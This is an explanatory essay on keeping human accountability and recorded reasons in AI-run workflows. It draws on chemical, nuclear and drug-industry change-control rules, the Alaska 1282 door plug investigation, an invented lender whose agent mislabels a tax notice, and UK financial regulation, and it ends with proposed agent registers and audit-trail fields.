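# Human accountability and recorded reasons in workflows run mostly by AI

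## What a change-control record contains and how AI work strains it

Change control is a procedure under which people propose, assess, authorise and record a change to a system before the change takes effect. Chemical plants, nuclear power stations, drug manufacturers and aircraft factories all use some form of it, largely because regulators require it. The record states what changed, why, who allowed it and what might go wrong. If something does go wrong, an investigator can read the record years later without relying on anyone's memory.

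The same questions arise when a business hands most of a lending or operations process to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a sequence of steps using tools such as databases or payment systems. The procedures that industry built for engineers and mechanics only partly fit this work.

Several terms in this field have narrower meanings than in everyday use. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. An AI agent can explain a decision, sometimes well, but it cannot be accountable because nobody can fine, sue or dismiss it. The owner is the named person who answers for a workflow, a decision or an accepted loss and has the authority to change or stop it. A clerk whose name is on a form but who has no power to halt the process is not an owner.

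The rationale consists of someone's recorded reasons for making a decision. Rejected evidence is information that counted against the decision and that the decision-maker considered but discounted or overruled. Evidence that nobody looked at is a gap rather than rejected evidence. Some engineering organisations also give dissenters a formal way to put an objection on file. An accepted loss is a harm or cost that a person with authority foresaw and agreed in writing to bear or impose. In some industries, only more senior people may accept larger risks.

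An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who or what took each action, on which inputs and under whose authority. It can be complete without including the rationale, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, it can show that an agent opened a document at 10:14 and closed it at 10:15 without showing why the document made no difference.

### What three American rules ask for

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, for sites that hold dangerous quantities of listed chemicals, such as at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia. Paragraph (l), "management of change", applies when an employer alters the chemicals, equipment, technology or procedures that such a process uses, or alters a building or other facility in a way that affects the process. It exempts "replacements in kind", such as swapping a worn pump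 for an identical one.

Suppose a cold-storage warehouse with 12,000 pounds of ammonia in its refrigeration system wants to run the compressors at a higher pressure through a hot summer. Nobody is buying equipment. Somebody wants to alter a setting. It is a change all the same, and before anyone makes it the employer's written procedure must deal with five points:

1. The technical basis. Here that would be the compressor maker's rating and a calculation that the pipework can take the pressure.
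2. The impact on safety and health. The system will run closer to the point at which its relief valves vent ammonia.
3. Modifications to operating procedures. Operators need new limits and new instructions for alarms.
4. The time period. The higher setting runs from June to September, say, and then somebody turns it back or starts the process again.
5. Authorisation requirements, meaning whose agreement the change needs.

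Before the altered process starts up, the employer must then inform and train the workers whose jobs the change affects. The employer must also update the plant's safety information and operating procedures.

Paragraph (l) requires the employer to have written procedures that address the five points. It does not explicitly require a signed form for every change, and it lets the employer decide who may authorise what. The same rule is stricter about inspections of process equipment, for which the employer must document the date, the inspector's name and the result each time. Paragraph (l) also does not require anyone to record that they accept the remaining risk. The full record that people associate with change control, with a reason, a named authoriser and a statement of accepted risk, combines good practice from several industries, so anyone who wants it for AI work will have to assemble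 it.

The nuclear rule supplies one of the missing parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each American reactor based partly on a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand. Under 10 CFR 50.59 (*Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR), an operator may change the plant or procedures described in the report without the NRC's prior approval if the change does not require an amendment to the technical specifications in the licence and does not meet any of eight criteria.

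Four of those criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of accidents and equipment malfunctions already in the safety report. Two more cover changes that would make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result. Another protects the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The last covers any departure from the evaluation method used in the safety analysis, so an operator who changes only how safety is calculated may still need permission.

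If the operator concludes that none of the eight applies, it must keep a written evaluation explaining why. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a report that briefly describes each such change and summarises its evaluation. It must keep records of changes to the facility until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years.

This rule is unusual because the operator has to write down why it did *not* ask. Most paperwork begins when somebody does something, so a judgement that a matter needs no further attention normally leaves no record. If that judgement turns out to be wrong, it is the first thing an investigator wants to see.

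The test may soon loosen. In July 2026 the NRC published a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, in response to an executive order on reforming the agency. Under the proposal, operators could use quantitative risk results to show that a change stays within the "minimal increase" limit, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 31 August 2026 as the close of public comment and 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. If the NRC adopts the proposal, more of the written evaluations will presumably rest on calculated probabilities.

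Drug manufacturers worry instead that someone will quietly alter a record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates their electronic records and signatures under 21 CFR Part 11. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* covers systems where the people responsible for the records also control access. Such a system must keep a secure, computer-generated audit trail that independently records the date and time of every operator entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. Edits must not obscure earlier entries, so if a technician corrects a storage temperature from 8 degrees to 5, both figures stay on file with the time of the correction. The company must also have written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions they initiate under their electronic signatures.

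The eCFR's *Signature manifestations* requires a signature under Part 11 to include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". On paper, a name at the foot of a page can mean that the signer wrote the text, read it, agrees with it or will answer for it. When one person does all four, there is no need to specify which is meant. When an AI system writes the text, the signature can no longer mean all four, so the record has to state which ones apply.

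The FDA probably enforces Part 11 less strictly than it is written. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a software vendor's guide, reports that the agency exercises enforcement discretion over some provisions, including some on audit trails. A vendor is a weak authority on a regulator's policy, but the report is reason enough not to assume that inspectors pursue everything the text requires.

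### The door plug on flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit opening the airline does not use as a door, and this one was about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Seven passengers and a flight attendant received minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. Four bolts should have kept the plug from sliding up off its stops. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that all four were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

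*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (NTSB, 2025) traces the missing bolts to the repair of five faulty rivets beside the door plug. Mechanics at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, could not replace the rivets without opening the plug, which meant removing its bolts. Because this disturbed an installation that Boeing had already accepted, the company's procedures required a removal record, a document listing the steps needed to restore the installation and the signatures required for each step, ending with quality assurance. Nobody wrote one, and on 19 September 2023 somebody closed the plug without its bolts. No inspector checked the closure, and by the next day wall panels covered the area.

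The factory had many other records. Staff had discussed access to the rivets in a message log since 1 September, and on the evening of the 17th one of them wrote, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." An entry at 7:00 the next morning recorded the door manager's report that a mechanic was opening the door. Investigators reconstructed the rest from badge logs, timecards, text messages and photographs. The plug was open by mid-morning on 18 September (the report gives 10:53 in one chapter and 10:35 in another). It was shut by about 18:39 on 19 September, when an employee sent a photograph in which three of the four bolt positions are visible and empty.

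Investigators never learned who opened or closed the plug. Dozens of people gave statements, including 24 members of the door team, and investigators interviewed 17 of Boeing's production staff. None of them said they knew who had done either job or why no removal record existed. The factory kept its security video for only 30 days. At a public hearing, Boeing's senior vice president of quality first said she believed the crew that prepares aircraft to leave the building had pushed the plug shut. After being taken through the timeline, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed it.

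According to the NTSB, investigators did not know who opened the plug, so they could not determine whether that person had enough training to understand why the record mattered. The evidence therefore could not distinguish a mechanic who had never learned about removal records and needed teaching from one who knew the rule and skipped it, perhaps because of schedule pressure or a habit of the shop floor.

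Despite the missing record, the NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that its staff needed to follow the removal process consistently. Other evidence supported that finding. The instruction on removals ran to more than 50 pages, contained more about when a record was unnecessary than about when to make one, and had figured in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023. Without the record, though, the investigators could not explain the removal itself.

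Two smaller details from Renton matter for AI work. On 6 September a contract mechanic stamped the rivets as replaced, but Boeing's quality staff noted the same day that they were "just painted over". His employer said he had confused the aircraft with another he was working on. A signed record can therefore describe the wrong aircraft. Then, on 20 September, a quality inspector gave the final sign-off for the area without looking at the aircraft. She checked that every step on the rivet paperwork was signed, and it was. No document mentioned the plug, so reviewing the documents could not reveal a problem with it. Nobody noticed that the removal record was missing until the accident.

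### An invented lender

The lender in this example and its figures are invented. It receives 400 small-business loan applications every working day, and each goes through twelve steps. AI agents do the first eleven, which include reading the form, fetching credit and tax records, and drafting a recommendation. Six credit officers are responsible for the last step, approval.

A bakery applies for a $50,000 loan. The agent retrieves documents that include a notice of tax arrears. It compares the names on the notice and the application, classifies the notice as belonging to a different firm with a similar name, and sets it aside. A credit officer approves the loan. The notice was in fact the bakery's, and the bakery defaults on the loan.

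Two weeks before the bakery applied, another agent, which writes and edits the lender's software, had tightened the name-matching rule. This rule sets how similar two names must be before the system treats them as one firm. Tightening it means that fewer applicants have strangers' debts wrongly added to their files, but the system misses more of the debts that applicants do have. A sensible lender might choose either a looser or a stricter setting.

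No part of this system broke, so an investigator at the lender who looks for a fault will find a matching rule that works as written. The National Academies advise the US government on science and engineering, and their *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes the general problem. Software does not wear out or snap as a physical part does. Unless it malfunctions, it keeps doing what its programmers specified, and the harm comes when the specification is wrong or incomplete, or when someone uses the software outside its intended setting.

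OSHA's five points apply quite well to the edit. The technical basis would be a count of how often the old rule had attached a notice to the wrong firm, and the safety impact would be an estimate of how many real debts the new rule would miss. The lender would also record whether officers should now check near-matches themselves (procedures), whether the edit was a trial or permanent (time), and who agreed to it (authorisation). If a manager had written that the lender would accept a certain number of missed notices to reduce false ones, the bakery's default could count as an accepted loss. It can't count as one without that written statement, even if the same manager would have signed it.

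The analogy is imperfect because plant rules govern changes to a system and leave its daily running to other procedures. The warehouse files nothing when a compressor starts, for example. By that standard, only the edit to the matching rule is a change (software teams have their own procedures for those), and the bakery's loan is ordinary operation. This distinction would hold for a fixed computer program, but it holds less well for an agent that selects its own steps, because the agent may treat one file differently from the next even though nobody has altered a rule. Setting aside the notice also closely resembles the nuclear case, because it was a finding that something needed no further attention, and the lender will later want to read the basis for that finding.

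### What the procedures take for granted

Existing change control depends on changes being few enough for people to write each one up. A nuclear operator can summarise every unapproved change for the NRC because there are not many of them. Door plugs were rarely opened at Renton. The factory built at least 30 aircraft a month, but door plug removal records from 2022 to September 2023 exist for only six. The agents at the invented lender take 4,400 steps a day, or about 1.1 million in a year of 250 working days. Hardly any of those steps will ever matter to anyone, and the step that disposed of the tax notice looked like the rest.

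High volume also has advantages. The rarity of the task at Renton was part of the trouble, since the one experienced door-team member was on leave and none of the door staff on duty that morning had ever opened a plug. The lender can sample, measure and test a step that software performs 400 times a day. Software can also write the log entry as part of performing the step. The NTSB observed that people who find a task cumbersome drift towards whatever takes least effort, and an automatic log removes that temptation. An agent could even draft a written evaluation of every step it takes, but there would be too few people to read them all, so somebody at the lender has to decide beforehand which kinds of step a person must see. An obvious place to begin would be steps where the agent has set aside a document that counts against the applicant.

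The procedures are also written for work done by a person who can answer questions about it. The audit-trail paragraph of Part 11 refers to "operator entries and actions", and the Code of Federal Regulations (2003) has the same wording, from a time when the operator was a person at a terminal. In the Flight 1282 investigation, 17 interviews failed to settle who had touched the plug, which is a warning against relying too much on interviews. But the investigators could at least question witnesses who had been in the building and had something to lose by lying, and compare their accounts.

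An investigator can learn much less from questioning an agent than from interviewing a person. Suppose the lender asks the agent, after the default, why it set the notice aside. The agent, which may by then be running on a newer model, will generate an answer from whatever text it receives at that moment. Unless the lender stored the agent's original working, the agent will have no memory of the bakery's file to consult. The answer could well be correct, but the investigator can check it only against the stored record, so the record has to contain the reasons that an interview once helped to supply.

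Signatures are a problem for the same reason. The officer signed to approve the loan, but nobody signed as author of the judgement that the notice belonged to another firm. Whether the officer saw the notice depends on what the lender chose to show on her screen, and whether anyone can find that out depends on which records it chose to keep.

Aviation has already faced a mild form of this problem. The National Academies point out that flight recorders, for all the data they collect, may capture the automatic flight system's mode but not the pilot's button presses, so analysts cannot always tell whether the pilot or the automation changed the mode. The same committee warns that altering certified flight software to record more is expensive, so designers need to decide early what to log. A lender can change its software far more cheaply, but it cannot go back and log decisions it has already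 made.

Finally, reviewers need enough time. OSHA requires employers to address its five points before a change and to train workers before start-up. At the lender, six officers working eight hours a day share 400 applications, which leaves 7.2 minutes for each one without breaks. Spending one minute on each of the agent's eleven steps would take 11 minutes. An officer with so little time reads the summary and approves, much as the inspector at Renton read the signatures.

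Regulators stopped attempting complete reviews some time ago, even for human work. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019), covers the documents in which a service provider argues, with evidence, that a changed system will be safe. The Authority considers it impractical to assess such a document completely, so the assessor chooses which parts to examine, and how closely, according to risk. In some fields the regulator does not examine low-risk changes at all and relies on the provider to follow its approved procedure. The Authority says it can only outline how to vary the effort, because nobody yet understands how to do so well enough for a formal method.

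Choosing by risk is probably the best the invented lender can do too, but a risk score can miss a risky file. The tax notice was the sign that the bakery's file was risky. Once the agent had set the notice aside, any score calculated from the remaining documents would have looked fine, and the file would have gone to the bottom of the pile. The Civil Aviation Authority describes the relevant risk as a combination of the danger of the change itself and the likelihood that the case for it contains errors. Considering the likelihood of errors could have helped, because an agent had rewritten the matching rule two weeks earlier. That is a good reason to expect errors in every file where the rule discarded a document, however clean the file looks.

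## Naming a person who answers for the AI's work

The only signature on the bakery's loan belongs to a credit officer who may never have seen the tax notice. The lender could list her as responsible for everything the agents did to the file. That would complete the form, but she would be responsible in name only, because she would still have no power to change how the agents work.

Companies normally settle who answers for what by delegating authority, and the person who delegates still answers for the work. The lender's board has the power to lend the firm's money. It passes part of that power to a chief risk officer, who passes a smaller part to the credit officers, in writing and with limits. If each officer may approve loans of up to $100,000 alone, the officer answers to the chief risk officer for the bakery's $50,000 loan, and the chief risk officer answers to the board for having set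 the limit.

An AI agent can receive permission to act, but it cannot join this chain, because nobody can hold it to account. The last person in the chain for the agents' eleven steps is whoever decided to hand those steps over. That person is easy to overlook when one agent passes part of a task, along with its login credentials, to another. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, write that companies rarely assign accountability explicitly in such chains of delegation, and that a series of steps, each with its own permission, can produce a result nobody approved. Something like that happened to the bakery's file. One agent had permission to edit the matching rule and another had permission to set documents aside, but nobody had approved a process in which tax arrears could go unnoticed.

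### Four things to own

Many companies record the division of work in a RACI chart, whose letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. "Responsible" and "accountable" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech, but in the chart the responsible party does the work and the accountable person answers for the result. By the usual convention, each task has exactly one accountable person. People listed as consulted give their views before the work goes ahead, and those listed as informed hear about it afterwards.

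For the invented lender, the chart has to cover at least four things that somebody can own.

| What somebody owns | Does the work | Answers for it | Gives a view first | Hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workflow: all twelve steps, and what officers see on screen | AI agents, credit officers | Head of small-business lending | Credit officers, compliance | Chief risk officer |
| The model: the AI model behind the agents, and the name-matching rule | Engineers, software-writing agent | Head of credit modelling | Head of small-business lending | Credit officers |
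| The decision: the bakery's loan | AI agents, then one credit officer | That credit officer | Nobody, below $100,000 | The bakery |
| The accepted loss: real debts that a tighter rule will miss | Head of credit modelling, who estimates them | Chief risk officer | Head of small-business lending | The board |

A working chart would list names and dates as well as job titles, because people change jobs and an investigator needs to know who held the post on the day in question.

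The four owners face different questions after the default. The head of credit modelling has to explain why the agent tightened the matching rule and how the edit was tested. The head of small-business lending has to explain why the officer's screen did not list the documents that agents had discarded. The credit officer has to explain why the loan looked sound based on what she saw. The chief risk officer has no decision to explain, because nobody asked her to accept any missed debts. The review should record that as a finding, since the edit went ahead without an owner for the harm it was likely to cause.

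The chart is less clear about who answers for the step that mattered most, setting the notice aside. Read strictly, it makes the credit officer accountable for the whole decision, including eleven steps she did not take. A fairer default would make the workflow's owner accountable for every agent step that no person sees, since the owner decided that no person needed to see it. The lender should write that default down in advance, because after a loss all four people have a reason to read the chart in their own favour.

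### Telling a real owner from a nominal one

Filling in a chart is quick, but the names in it may mean very little. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, write mainly about the companies that build the most advanced AI, but they apply the same ideas to banks and hospitals. In their account, a person controls a system if she can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and has something to lose by failing to do so. In a workflow like the lender's, an owner therefore needs authority to stop the work, access to the information that would show a problem, and time to use that information, and she must face consequences if she neglects it.

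Suppose the lender names the credit officer as owner of everything done to the bakery's file.

- Authority: she can refuse this loan, but she cannot halt the agents or restore the old matching rule.
- Information: she sees a summary that leaves out the notice, unless she goes looking for it.
- Time: she has 7.2 minutes.
- Consequences: the lender can discipline or dismiss her.

She meets only the last condition in full, so the lender has found somebody to punish without gaining any control over the agents.

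The head of small-business lending is a better candidate, but she may need the technology department's agreement to switch the agents off. Even if she doesn't, six officers cannot process 400 applications a day by hand, and few managers will use a stop that closes the business. Her authority therefore depends on having a fallback, such as a smaller daily intake or a return to the previous version of the software. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop that nobody has used or tested as unproven. The lender could test this one on a quiet afternoon and time how long the agents take to halt.

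She also needs a regular count of the documents that agents set aside, the agents' reasons, and access to the files behind the count. She can't read 2,000 applications a week, but she could read twenty, at perhaps fifteen minutes each, if the lender relieved her of five hours of other work.

The consequences for the owner are harder to get right. If her bonus rises with the number of loans, stopping the agents costs her money this month, while a bad rule may take a year to show up in defaults. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the pay and promotion of people who challenge a decision should not depend on whether it goes ahead. Penalising the owner for every bad outcome causes a different problem. The same researchers give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and a lending manager in that position would turn bakeries away. They propose that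 a review judge the decision by what people knew at the time and by whether anyone answered warnings in writing. Nobody should then be penalised for a sensible loan that goes bad, while ignoring a warning should count against whoever did so, even if the loan is repaid.

### Doubts about whether anyone can answer

*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, gives the best-known argument that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for what a machine does. Matthias reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming them would be unjust, and there is nobody else to blame. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which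 nobody is responsible.

The argument applies even if the lender's agents don't learn from one file to the next, because nobody can say beforehand exactly how an agent will treat an unfamiliar document. But an owner can often know how frequently a process fails without knowing which cases will fail. The lender could run a thousand old files with known answers through the agents and count the notices they wrongly discarded. Somebody can fairly answer for choosing to run a process with that error rate. This reply is weaker for kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, and Matthias still has a point in those cases.

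Even where each part is predictable, responsibility can become spread thinly among the people involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. Thompson argued against both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group as a whole. He defended judging individuals on their own contributions, though people sometimes cite him as if he had concluded that nobody is responsible. The lender's chart roughly follows his advice, but it works less well if every contribution was reasonable on its own, as the stricter rule, short summary and quick approval at the lender might have been.

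*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that a human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protect the technology. The title compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish studied accidents including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. On flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly a confusing aircraft by hand. Much of the blame fell on them. The credit officer is clearly at risk of being blamed in the same way.

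Dan Davies described nearly the reverse problem in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In what he calls an "accountability sink", a decision comes from a policy or process, so the employee who delivers it cannot change it and the customer's complaint reaches nobody who can. A familiar example is an airline gate agent who apologises for a rebooking policy. The lender would have created an accountability sink if an officer could tell a rejected applicant only that the system had declined the loan. Naming an owner directly remedies Davies's problem but can easily make Elish's worse, which is why the four conditions matter more than the name.

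Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied to the pessimists in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by separating four things people want when they ask who is responsible. Culpability means that somebody deserves blame. Moral accountability is the ability of the people involved to understand what they did and explain it to others. Public accountability means that officials explain themselves to citizens. Active responsibility is a person's awareness of a duty to prevent harm and willingness to act on it. Nobody may deserve blame for the bakery's loan, but the lender can still have someone who can explain it and someone whose job is to stop it happening again.

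One proposed remedy is to design for "meaningful human control". The system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and at least one person involved in designing or using it should understand it and recognise their own responsibility for it. This is a philosophical standard, and a lender would still have to decide what evidence meets it.

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, proposes that a person of high enough standing could agree in advance to bear responsibility for what a military robot does, even if nothing else connects that person to the harm. The chief risk officer's signature on an accepted loss would work partly like this. Holding her responsible seems fair only if she understood what she was signing and was free to refuse.

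There is a good case for holding only the lender to account, and not individuals. The lender keeps the savings from automation, has money to compensate people, can redesign the process and outlasts any manager. Courts already make employers pay for many wrongs that their employees commit at work. But a fine on a company falls on its shareholders, while the managers who made the decision may have left with their bonuses. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded by holding individuals to account as well as firms.

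### Named owners in British finance

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms in the UK. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. Many firms must also keep a map showing how the statements fit together. The certification part covers less senior staff who could do significant harm, and the firm itself must confirm each year that they are fit for the job.

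A bad outcome alone does not make a senior manager liable. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two routes by which regulators can act. In the first, the manager's firm breaks a rule in the manager's area, and the manager has failed to take the steps that a regulator could reasonably expect to prevent it. In the second, the manager breaches a code of conduct, which includes a duty to take reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control. In both cases, the regulator has to prove that what the manager did beforehand fell short.

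Regulators have used these powers over a failed technology project. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised its main supplier properly. The case did not involve AI, but a bank that buys its AI agents from a supplier depends on that supplier in much the same way.

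There is no senior management function for AI alone, and the FCA and PRA told Parliament that none was needed. The chief operations officer usually answers for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that other managers could avoid responsibility by saying it belongs to those two. If the invented lender were a British bank and its head of small-business lending were a senior manager, she would probably have to show that she had taken reasonable steps to oversee the agents in her own area.

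Lawyers at Addleshaw Goddard test the rules on a manager who approves a tool after a successful pilot. She has received advice that the tool may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and she sets up imperfect safeguards. The average wait for a decision falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same result sooner, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The lawyers see strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but consider the point open under the present rules.

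How far the manager is to blame would depend largely on what happened after launch. At 400 applications a day, a 5% failure rate would affect 20 customers on the first day and 100 by the end of the first working week. She could justify her original approval, but not letting the failures continue into the third month if reports had been reaching her all along.

This kind of uncertainty led the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a report by MPs, to ask for guidance. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about it. MPs had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks because the tools were opaque. In terms of the four conditions, those managers faced consequences but lacked the information.

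The FCA agreed in March to share examples of good and poor practice. Its board had also commissioned the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance. The review, published in July, left the senior managers regime unchanged, although law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, anticipated some clarification for autonomous AI. The FCA published the examples on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), which contains 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

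National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some firms had deployed AI before deciding who governed it. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. In examples of good practice, senior managers took reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their own areas and sought expert help when they needed it. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to say who oversees AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them.

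This does not seem to fully answer the committee. The FCA's examples create no new expectations, and "take reasonable steps to understand the risks" mostly restates the test that managers had found unclear. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. A manager in the 95% case still can't look up how much testing would have been enough.

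The question of who answers for an AI's work is already a practical one in financial services. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out. The respondents do not represent the whole industry. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agents that act on customers' behalf. It would cover who an agent is, what authority it has been given and who is accountable for it.

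### Tying each agent to an owner

Some proposals from 2026 name an owner for each agent, rather than listing what each manager answers for, as a statement of responsibilities does. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an agent stores its instruction without the purpose behind it, and may keep running after the person who set it up has changed jobs. They want a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose in that owner's words, no more permissions than the purpose requires, and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews the entry.

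The entry for the lender's document-sorting agent might read:

- Owner: the head of small-business lending, by name.
- Purpose: "Decide which of the records we fetch belong to the applicant."
- Permissions: read applications, credit records and tax records, and mark a record as irrelevant. It may not delete records or contact applicants.
- Expiry: 31 March.

The register would list the software-writing agent separately, under the head of credit modelling. If the agent had been allowed to draft changes to the matching rule but not put them into use, a person would have had to approve the edit that hid the bakery's arrears. That person might well have approved it, since it looked sensible, but the investigator could at least have used the register to find out whom to ask.

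Kurtz and Krawiecka go further on permissions. They favour granting an agent access only when a task needs it and withdrawing it once the task ends. They also describe a model that records every delegation between agents as a separate, verifiable relationship, so an investigator could follow a chain of agents back to its start.

The evidence is thin. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work, while only a fifth had a set way of shutting down agents they no longer needed. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the researchers warn readers to treat it as rough. Even if the figures are right, they show only that companies lose track of agents, not that a register prevents harm. The researchers also examined fifty older safeguards and found that almost all had begun as a single rule that one party adopted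 without waiting for others, which is encouraging for a lender that wants to start alone. But they concede that none of the theories behind their measures establishes that the measures will work.

Kurtz and Krawiecka rely on the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which cost at least $5.4 billion and which they attribute to "a single ungoverned automated agent". The cause was a faulty update to security software, so the outage supports change control but gives little reason to register AI agents in particular.

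Whether a register is useful may depend on how many entries it has. Twelve agents with quarterly expiry dates would need 48 renewals a year, few enough for an owner to think about each one. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities, which include simple access tokens as well as agents, outnumber human ones in large organisations by more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, a lender with 200 staff would have more than 16,000 of them. If it registered them all, people would soon renew entries without reading them, so the lender would have to reserve full entries for agents that can affect a customer or change a rule.

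A register also works only within its owner's authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs from those that meet under rules shared by several organisations, or on the open internet with no common authority. It argues that some failures between organisations' agents are beyond the controls of any single organisation. If a credit bureau's agent sent the lender's agent the wrong firm's record, the head of small-business lending could stop her own agent from using it, but she would have to rely on a contract or a regulator to stop the bureau's agent from sending the same record to other lenders.

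## The audit trail of what the AI did

The head of small-business lending would have to show what a credit bureau's agent sent, when it arrived and what her own agent did with it before she could hold the bureau to its contract over a wrong record. After the bakery's default, she has similar questions about the tax notice. The agents have no memory of either event, so she depends on the audit trail.

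### Three entries from the bakery's file

The lender's software could write an entry each time an agent reads a record, uses a tool or hands work to another agent. If each of the agents' 4,400 daily steps produced five entries, the software would write 22,000 a day. The table shows three invented entries dated 12 March. In the first, the case agent, which coordinates the work on one application, hands the bakery's records to the document-sorting agent.

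| Field | Entry 3412 | Entry 3422 | Entry 3466 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:13:52 | 10:14:05 | 10:15:02 |
| Agent and model version | Case agent 2.1; supplier's model, January release | Document-sorting agent 4.0; same model | Document-sorting agent 4.0; same model |
| Instructions in force | Case instructions, version 12 | Sorting instructions, version 9 | Sorting instructions, version 9; matching rule, version 7 (names must score 0.92) |
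| Inputs and their source | Application form, from the bakery; six records, from outside databases | Tax notice, from the state tax database | Tax notice, from entry 3422; similarity score of 0.88, from the name-comparison tool |
| Tool call | Hand over task: sort six records | Open the notice | Mark the notice as irrelevant |
| Output | Task accepted | Text of the notice: $18,400 owed | Notice removed from the officer's summary |
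| Authority relied on | Workflow approved by the head of small-business lending | Agent register: may read tax records | Agent register: may mark a record as irrelevant |
| Parent task | Entry 3390: open the bakery's application | Entry 3412 | Entry 3412 |

Entry 3466 records the action that hid the arrears. It needs a number as well as a time because agents work in parallel, and two can write to the log in the same second. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype logging system that sends all events through a single writer and numbers them in order.

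The agent and the model have separate versions because different people change them. The agent is the lender's own software, while the model it runs on usually belongs to a supplier that updates it on its own schedule.

Copying the instructions into every entry would fill pages, so the software can store the text once and cite the version. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes recording an agent's objectives, constraints, permissions and settings when it starts work. In entry 3466, the most useful detail is the version of the matching rule. Version 6, which the software-writing agent replaced on 26 February, required a score of only 0.85, so the notice would have stayed in the file. An investigator who looked up the rule a year later without a version number would find the version in use by then.

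An audit trail needs to record the content of each input as well as its source. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent calling a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call.

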